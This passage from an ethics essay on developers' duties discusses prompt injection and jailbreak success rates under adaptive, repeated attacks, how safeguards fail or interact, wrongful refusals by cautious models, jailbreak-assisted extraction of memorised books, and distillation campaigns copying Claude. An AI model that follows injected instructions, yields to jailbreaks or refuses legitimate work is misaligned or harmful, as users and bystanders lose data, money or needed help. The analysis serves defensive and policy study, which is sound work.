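Tests on newer systems also show that attacks succeed more often when attackers can retry or adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injection on seven AI agents across 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compared defences that developers can add to these agents. For one kind of agent, attackers who adapted raised the compromise rate with the best defence from 36.9% to 69.8%.

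Better models are also better attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

The lowest published attack success rates come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding on one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. For the best model from another company, the chance within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most it was between 24% and 53%. However, Anthropic warns that fixed lists of attacks like this one can give a false sense of security, so it also reports the harder tests below, with and without its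 additional safeguards. These safeguards are probes that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions and, in the browser test, a further check on the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
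| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

The browser result is very good, though testers first developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The coding results are much worse. Anthropic points out that the coding attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target in advance and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to read 57% as a forecast, but the two coding rows differ only in the attacker, so the 9% in the upper row isn't a forecast either.

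Even a fixed test's results can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card gives a figure of 4.8% for Opus 5, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

Jailbreaks are still possible. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective class of attack succeeded in roughly 5% to 9% of attempts against three Claude models. Simple persuasion in a single message worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is as well protected as its predecessor, and has to test each release.

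Progress has been slower for the image classifiers in the road sign example. Kevin Eykholt, who led that experiment, returned to the subject with colleagues from IBM and Stony Brook in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that a decade of research had found little that worked beyond additional training on adversarial examples.

### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

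An attack that works once in a hundred attempts sounds like a small risk, but a hostile message costs almost nothing to send, and the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is more than 99%.

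*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, uses the same formula as a baseline. In early experiments, an attacker that revised its jailbreak over ten turns did no better than one that repeated the first attempt ten times. The formula can therefore give a reasonable first estimate when the number of attempts is small.

The formula that treats attempts as independent becomes less reliable as attempts accumulate. Gray Swan measured a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. One likely reason is that 4.7% is an average across situations where the attack often works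 and others where it almost never does, and where it almost never works, repeating it achieves little. The average understates the danger to people in situations where the attack often works.

The formula for independent attempts can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed about 27% of the time, but the adaptive attacker reached 65%. A developer can't infer the risk of a long campaign from the success rate of a single attempt, and so has to test with repeated attempts.

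An attacker can also try once against many people. If a message works on 0.1% of the assistants that read it, a thousand recipients will include one victim on average. These failures are unlikely to be independent, since the recipients may all use the same model. Anthropic describes an email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. A weakness may therefore harm nobody for months and then many people in a day. Different companies' products can also share weaknesses. *BrowseSafe++* found 284 tasks, 28% of the total, on which attacks succeeded against all seven agents.

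### The Hand test

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, collided with a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

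B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours. Lawyers now call his formula the Hand test, the best-known attempt to say how much care is enough.

Most defences against evasion lower the probability of harm without removing it. The useful comparison is then between the cost of a defence and the expected loss it prevents. If a defence cuts the yearly probability from P₀ to P₁, the developer owes it when

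B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose a developer sells an email assistant that handles financial documents. A successful attack would cost the people affected $5 million, and the chance of one in a given year is 10%. A filter on incoming email costs $200,000 a year and would cut that chance to 4%. This would reduce expected annual losses by 6% of $5 million, or $300,000, which is more than the filter costs, so the developer owes it under the Hand test. Adding a second model to review each of the assistant's actions would cost another $200,000 a year and cut the chance from 4% to 2%. This would reduce expected annual losses by only $100,000, so the developer doesn't owe it.

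The developer should consider the two defences separately. Together they cost $400,000 and save the same amount, so a developer who looked only at the totals might reject both, including a filter that is clearly worth buying.

With the filter alone, the expected loss is still $200,000 a year, and the reviewer would have prevented half of it. The developer has not been negligent, so the victims bear this loss unless another rule, such as strict liability, shifts it to the developer.

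P, the yearly probability of harm, depends not only on the attack success rates above but also on how often people attack the product and how often a successful attack injures anyone. The success rates are more useful for estimating how much a defence reduces the risk. In Anthropic's harder coding test, for example, the probes cut successful attempts from 57% to 13%. A developer that could run such an effective safeguard cheaply would need a good reason to leave it switched off.

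Courts could examine choices of this kind after an accident. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it met the standard of care. They want to stop a system's autonomy from hiding the human decisions that shaped it, such as a decision to save money on a filter.

### Objections to the Hand test

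One objection is that P is poorly known. Suppose the true probabilities in the example are twice the developer's estimates, so that the filter cuts the yearly risk from 20% to 8% and the reviewer cuts it from 8% to 4%. The reviewer then prevents $200,000 in expected harm, equal to its cost, and if the risks were any higher, the developer would owe that protection too. An error this large would not be surprising, since a better attack can raise the measured success rate against a single defence from 2% to 96%. The number of attacks is even harder to estimate, because so many go unrecorded.

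The errors also tend to favour the developer, which usually chooses the test and pays for the defence. A partial remedy is to use a range of probabilities, set its upper end from adaptive tests with many attempts, and lean towards requiring the precaution if the Hand test supports it across much of that range. This keeps the Hand test usable, but the result is less precise than the formula suggests.

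A deeper objection is that the Hand test ignores who bears the loss. A total of $5 million could mean that 50,000 customers each lose $100, which a bank may refund, or that a few people suffer life-changing injuries. The test gives the same result in both cases. If the loss includes earnings, the test also gives more weight to the safety of rich victims than poor ones. It also sets one group's losses against another group's savings. The developer and its customers save $200,000 when the developer leaves out the reviewer, while part of the extra risk falls on people whose messages happen to be in a customer's inbox.

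A defender of the test could answer the first two points by changing how L is measured, giving serious injuries more weight and using the same value for every person's life and health. That would improve the test, but a contractualist would still refuse to weigh many small savings against one person's grave injury.

Still, a strong argument for the test is that a developer can't buy every defence. If spending $200,000 on a reviewer prevents $100,000 of harm, spending it on something else might prevent much more. Without any comparison of costs and risks, the demand for "adequate" security either has no limit or requires only what the developer was already doing.

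The Hand test is therefore more convincing as a minimum than as a complete account of what developers owe. A developer that omits a precaution worth more than it costs can offer victims little justification, provided L includes everyone's losses. Raff and colleagues' calculation doesn't meet that condition because it counts only the company's own exposure. When a precaution costs more than it is worth, whether the developer still owes it should depend on the harm. Leaving out the reviewer seems acceptable if the likely result is some refundable card fraud, but it is much harder to defend if bystanders who gain nothing from the product are likely to be severely injured.

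### The impossibility objection

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer might therefore argue that if nobody can build a model that resists every attack, it has no duty to build one, and the victims of the attacks that get through have no complaint.

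No defence is complete, and a developer can't even confirm that a model is fully robust. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi explain in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* that this would mean testing every possible disturbance of the input, and there are far too many. The developer still has a duty to the people an attack could harm, but that duty moves from the model to the system around it. A developer that can't make a model safe against every hostile email may still be able to decide what the model can do after reading one. It can limit what the system may do, keep a person in control of important actions or, if neither is enough, not deploy the system for that purpose.

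Taddeo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI that guards computer networks. They distinguish trust, which means delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, from reliance, which keeps some control, including the power to stop. Because nobody can predict how the system will behave under attack, they think trust is unjustified but reliance is acceptable. They recommend monitoring the system constantly and comparing it with a copy run under controlled conditions. They accept that this may be too expensive for an ordinary business, which might adopt only part of it, but they would require all of it for critical infrastructure. Like the Hand test, their standard requires more protection where the potential harm is greater.

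According to Anthropic, an agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to prompt injection. A developer can remove one of these abilities. An assistant that summarises email but can't send anything may still produce a false summary, but it can't forward the user's files to a stranger. If the product needs both abilities, software outside the model can check each action against fixed permissions, which a hostile instruction can't change even if it takes over the model.

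Some evidence suggests that controls outside the model resist attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such control, Progent, on three workplace applications. In the most vulnerable application, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time. With Progent, the average success rate across all three was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The paper calls the contrast with other defences suggestive but not conclusive, because it tested only one adaptive attack, written by hand.

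Limiting what an agent can do is also an incomplete defence, because permissions protect a user's bank account better than they protect a user who acts on false advice. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attacks against Sonnet 5 changed something in an application on 8% of the relevant tasks, but corrupted the agent's answer on 41%.

Eykholt and colleagues criticise researchers for expecting a defence to be almost perfect on its own, although a model is normally a small part of a larger system. They note that an attacker usually has to study the target first, which can take enough queries to be noticed, and that other safeguards can interrupt the attack at that stage. Several imperfect defences may therefore be adequate together. How much they add depends on whether they fail for different reasons, since two filters that miss the same attacks are hardly better than one.

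A developer can require the user's approval before an agent sends money, deletes files or shares documents. This works best when requests are rare and easy to understand. Someone who has to approve fifty actions a day will probably stop reading them, and the requirement then protects the developer's legal position more than it protects the user. Approval is also useless when there is no time to think, as when a car misreads a road sign at speed.

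A developer can nearly always decline to release a product, so the impossibility of a complete defence can't excuse a release that was too dangerous. But some remaining risk doesn't necessarily make a release wrong. The burden of declining is the benefits people lose, and the developer has to compare this with the expected harm. For a car that might prevent many ordinary accidents, the burden could be very large. For an assistant that pays emailed invoices without asking, it is the few seconds per invoice that the user would have saved. In most cases, the developer can leave out the dangerous function and release the rest.

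### What defences cost other people

A defence costs the developer money, and it may also deprive users and bystanders of something they were entitled to.

Filters and cautious models sometimes turn away people with legitimate needs. Anthropic tested its models as coding agents, without its additional safeguards, on 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones that involved security work, running each request ten times. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 was stricter, refusing 90.7% of the malicious requests and helping with 96.9% of the legitimate ones.

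Replacing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 would raise the refusal rate for malicious requests by more than it would raise the failure rate for honest ones, but there are far more honest users. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one. The replacement would then fail about 28 more honest users per thousand and stop only one more malicious request for every 14,000 or so honest ones, which is nearly 400 additional failures for each additional malicious request refused. This may be justified if the malicious request would have led to a serious attack on a hospital, but not if it would have led to a nuisance. Many of the people refused will also be security staff trying to protect others, so refusing them will weaken some defences elsewhere.

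However, the trade-off varies between models. In the same test, the related model Claude Mythos 5 refused malicious requests at the same rate as Sonnet 5 while helping with 99.0% of the legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. A developer that blames a high rate of wrongful refusals on safety should therefore be able to show that no better design was available.

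Sometimes a developer knowingly accepts more wrongful refusals for a while. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false positives. This is reasonable if wrongly allowing a request could cause grave harm, but the people refused are owed notice of the policy and some way to have their case reviewed.

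A safeguard against one attack can weaken the defence against another, protecting some people at the expense of others. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and Anthropic found that every successful prompt injection occurred on those requests. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter exists to protect third parties from users who want help with hacking, but in this test it exposed the agent's own users to hostile text. Anthropic says it is working on how the safeguards interact. A developer that assesses each safeguard separately would miss this effect.

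Monitoring makes repeated attacks easier to stop, and OpenAI lists "offline detection" among its protections against cyber abuse, alongside refusals and automatic filters. But to find the few accounts that are probing a model, a company may have to keep and analyse the conversations of many innocent users, some of whom will have discussed their health or work in confidence. Stored conversations can also be stolen. Users therefore have a stronger objection to monitoring than to a filter that runs once and keeps nothing. A developer should prefer to limit the system's abilities where that would be as effective, and otherwise keep only the records it needs, for as long as it needs them.

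A stricter defence may burden some groups more than others. When a face recognition service such as ID.me tightens its checks against masks and deepfakes, it is likely to reject more genuine applicants too, and any groups for which the system is already less accurate may bear most of the increase. Suppose a new setting turns away 1% of genuine applicants in one group and 4% in another of the same size. The overall rate of 2.5% hides this difference, and some of those rejected may be waiting for unemployment benefits they need to pay the rent. The Hand test hides it too, because B, the burden of the precaution, is a total, just as the loss is. A developer should measure the errors for each group before it tightens the check, and make sure that rejected applicants can quickly reach a person who can verify their identity another way.

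## What is owed when data or the model itself can be extracted

Someone whose address a model gives to a stranger usually never finds out, unlike an applicant who fails a face recognition check, who knows at once and can complain. A developer therefore has to meet most of its obligations to the people whose data it uses before release, when it decides what to collect and how to train. When someone copies the model itself, the developer is the first victim, and what it owes anyone else is less clear.

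### Why models memorise

Training a language model adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token, a word or part of a word, that comes next in the training text. The general patterns of English are enough to predict that "sincerely" follows "yours" at the end of a letter, but no general pattern predicts the digits of someone's phone number, so training can reduce the error on those digits only by storing them in the parameters. Storage is more likely when a passage is repeated, because each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage occurring ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one occurring once.

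Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from its training data, about 38 words, and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This test works poorly on commercial chatbots because developers train them to converse, not just to continue a text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues instead tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, supplying only each book's opening words. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, since a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training data ended and failed to extract it.

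The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

These results are atypical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily, and even so most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. Developers have since replaced all four models. The figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary data subject, because a famous novel exists online in many copies, whereas a private person's address may appear on one or two pages.

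The low figure for GPT-4.1 understates how much of the book the model had memorised. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more persistent approach extracted passages from elsewhere in the book, so the refusal had hidden memorised text without removing it. Refusals and filters also protect people only while the developer controls the model. Cooper and colleagues had earlier reproduced almost all of the same book from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

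### Collecting less, removing duplicates and testing

The surest protection is to train the model without personal data it doesn't need. Phone numbers, bank details and identity numbers follow recognisable formats, so software can easily find and remove many of them, and an assistant can write letters just as well without having seen a real person's account number. Names are harder to deal with, because a model that had never seen any couldn't answer questions about a head of government. Removing names also doesn't always hide who people are. In a small town, an age and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify a patient.

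Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Removing duplicates is a small burden and may even improve the product, so it passes the Hand test for almost any estimate of the harm. It is still only a partial remedy, because a person's address may appear on fifty differently worded pages.

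The developer then has to test for what remains, and the result can depend on the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares exact matching with a measure that also counts near matches. For one passage, the estimated chance of extraction was zero with exact matching but 86% when up to five small edits were allowed. Larger models generally showed more risk. Near matches matter to a data subject because a phone number with a missing space still reaches the same phone.

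A test that uses only famous books is also a poor measure of the risk to private people. A developer can plant invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and check whether the finished model reveals them. This measures the risk to rare personal details without exposing anyone. As with evasion, the tests should include attackers who adapt and try many times, and the developer should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model.

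### What differential privacy guarantees

A test can find a leak but can't prove there are none, because someone may invent a better attack. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits what any attack can reveal about a single record, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Let D be a set of training data, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. Training involves chance, so the procedure M could produce many different models from the same data. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

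Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε measures the possible loss of privacy, not the limit on changes to a picture in an evasion attack. When ε is close to zero, training would produce much the same range of models with or without any one person's record. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the limit on privacy loss fails.

The inequality translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks it equally likely that a person's record was or wasn't in the data. By Bayes' rule, examining the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence that the record was there can't exceed

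e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The table gives this limit for several values of ε, together with the limit for an attacker who starts out thinking the chance is only 1 in 10,000.

| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 23% |

With ε at 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection against an attacker who already has reason to suspect that a neighbour was in a study, though it guarantees some against a stranger searching the general population. The guarantee sets an upper limit on what an attack can reveal, and real attacks often reveal much less, so a model trained with ε at 8 may resist every known attack. A developer that relies on this resistance should present it as a test result, not a mathematical guarantee.

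Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. If ε is 1 and eight records concern the same person, that person gets only the weaker guarantee of ε = 8. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates or define a record as everything one person contributed. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. If a medical model learns that a drug damages the liver, it reveals something about everyone who takes the drug, whether or not they were in the study.

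To achieve differential privacy, a developer usually limits how far each training example can move the parameters and adds random noise to each training step. The noise lowers accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard test of image classification, with ε at 8, when ordinary training could exceed 95%. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

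Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. In a medical model, these could be patients with a rare disease, who also have the most to lose if an attacker finds out that they were in the study.

It is hard to argue that every developer of a general-purpose assistant must accept a five-year setback to protect text that is mostly public already. The case for accepting one is much stronger when a model is trained on hospital records or private messages. A developer can often reduce the setback by training on public text without differential privacy and using it only when adapting the model to the private records. If even that makes a diagnostic model too inaccurate to help patients, the developer can keep the model inside the hospital and restrict who may query it.

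### When a developer may call a model anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered whether AI models can be anonymous. The Board rejected, as a general rule, the argument developers are tempted to make that a model holds no personal data because it consists only of numbers. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

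The board expects authorities to decide case by case, looking at how the developer chose its data, what it did to reduce identifiability, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and model inversion. The developer has to document all this. If the documents don't show that its measures were effective, an authority may find that it has failed to account for its use of the data, as it is required to do, and data protection law continues to apply to the model.

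On this approach, whether a model counts as anonymous depends on the attacks available at the time. When extracting most of a book costs $2.44, it is difficult to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try. A model may also be anonymous while it stays inside a company but lose that status once the developer publishes its weights, because outsiders can then attack it without filters or query limits.

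The board sets no number for how unlikely extraction must be, and even a tiny rate can affect many people. If attackers could recover the address of one person in a million, a model trained on the data of 100 million people would expose 100 of them. A developer that reports its tests and the rate it found is more honest than one that simply calls the model anonymous. This matters most when people rely on the claim, such as when a hospital hands over records because a developer promised that no patient could be identified.

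### The memorised lyrics

The Munich Regional Court took a similar view of memorised text in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine songs, sometimes with small changes. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court found copying both in the model itself and when ChatGPT gave the lyrics to a user. OpenAI argued that its model only strings together likely words. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values, because people can get them back out.

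EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling a training set, but not the copies that training leaves inside the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages.

Meese reports that the court also held OpenAI liable for the outputs because GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a song, but accepted that responsibility might pass to a user who "provoked" the output. In the book experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced the text without a jailbreak, so their operators would find it hard to blame the user. A jailbreak might shift responsibility for the output, but on the court's reasoning the developer would still be responsible for the copy in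 the model. This division is fair because the attacker chooses to extract the text but did not put it in the model.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court acknowledged the difficulty of removing data from a trained model. The court still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests output filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. Because removal is difficult, developers have good reason to be careful about what goes into the training data, and the difficulty does little to excuse those who weren't.

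The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German news report. That ruling isn't final either. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the underlying questions in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian case about press articles. An Advocate General, who advises the court, concluded in a non-binding opinion in November 2026 that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert.

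American courts have so far ruled differently. Ahmed and colleagues cite two rulings that training can be fair use. In both, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Measurements of extraction may therefore matter in US cases too.

### The campaigns to copy Claude and its rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large distillation attacks on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

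The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further attacks by seven Chinese companies, including the original three, and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
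| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese firms. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

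Neither accuser is neutral, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government competes with China. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that. This error is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't make the general accusation false, and several American firms have reported similar activity.

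Anthropic's February post doesn't give the accused companies' side. The Chinese government has objected to the American response. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. This threat of retaliation leaves open whether the copying took place.

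Developers say their defences are improving. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the figure refers to Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports a similar improvement on an internal benchmark, where the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

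Even a 90% cut, applied to a campaign of Alibaba's size, would leave the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Copiers can also learn from answers alone. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Xu (许) describes Anthropic's experiment with models trained on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

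### Whether developers owe it to others to prevent copying

One of Anthropic's reasons for stopping distillation is the danger to other people. It trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and adds filters around the model. A copy may acquire Claude's abilities without these safeguards. If the copier then sells or publishes it, criminals can use it against people who have never dealt with either company. The argument resembles *Gaither v. Myers*, where a driver who left the keys in the car could be liable to a stranger whom the thief injured. If a developer can prevent the theft of a dangerous model at reasonable cost, it seems to owe that protection to the people a copy might harm.

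Some evidence supports the argument. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. It also says Zhipu deliberately targeted the hacking abilities of American models before releasing GLM 5.3. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, then gave up and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If this account is right, a model's safeguards affect what a copier can take from it.

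However, copying doesn't by itself make a model unsafe. The copier could have added safeguards but chose not to, and a criminal then makes a second free choice by misusing the copy. The original developer is therefore further from the harm than a developer whose own model a criminal has jailbroken, and its duty is weaker. On Feinberg's account of intervening choices, the more predictable those choices are, the less they weaken the duty. A developer that has watched several companies release poorly protected copies should expect another such release.

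Developers also have a commercial interest in stopping cheap competitors, which they can disguise by appealing to public safety. The safety argument may still be right, because preventing extraction can protect both the developer's business and the public, but outsiders have reason to look at what the developer does. A developer concerned about third parties would protect dangerous abilities first, keep improving the safeguards on its older models, and share its safety methods with competitors, including those it dislikes. Xu reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid use by distillers, and describes the lost revenue as meaningful. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but less than it might seem, because the secrets it protects may be worth more than the sales.

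Distillation is often useful and legitimate. Anthropic accepts that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call it a useful research technique. Cheaper models benefit people who can't afford the best ones. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The clearest marks of wrongdoing are false identities and stolen credit cards and access keys, which harm people whatever the model is for. A university group that openly pays for a few thousand answers to train a small model may break the terms of service but creates no comparable danger.

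A developer that defends its own model while dismissing complaints about memorised books is inconsistent in its own favour. Companies that trained on authors' books without asking now object when others train on their models' answers without asking. The cases differ because the distillers used fraud and broke terms they had accepted, but the authors had accepted no terms and had even less chance to protect themselves.

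Open-weight models make the danger from copying harder to judge. A copy adds little danger if an equally capable model is already free to download. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so copying a closed model adds danger mainly through what it can do that the open ones can't. But the existence of open models doesn't show that copying is harmless, because earlier copying may have helped to produce them. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

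The duty to third parties is therefore strongest for abilities that could cause mass harm and that no open model yet provides. For ordinary programming or office work, preventing copies mainly protects the developer's commercial interests, and the developer shouldn't impose much on its users in the name of safety.

### What the defences impose on honest users

The US agencies recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also advise developers to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that a model trained on them learns less. This last recommendation is the hardest to justify, because a researcher or small business that looks suspicious may unknowingly receive a worse answer and rely on it in a medical study or a piece of software. If a filter blocked the request instead, the user would know and could at least complain or go elsewhere.

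Anthropic has already had to apologise for a related choice. It launched Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see, because it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model sooner. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should have visibility into the safeguards. A developer may need to keep its exact detection method secret, but it can still refuse openly.

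O'Shei argues that customers pay for a model's reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong, possibly before it does something destructive, though he accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable. If he is right, hiding the reasoning to prevent copying weakens one of the user's defences against prompt injection. A developer that withholds the full reasoning should at least give users an accurate summary and a complete record of the agent's actions.

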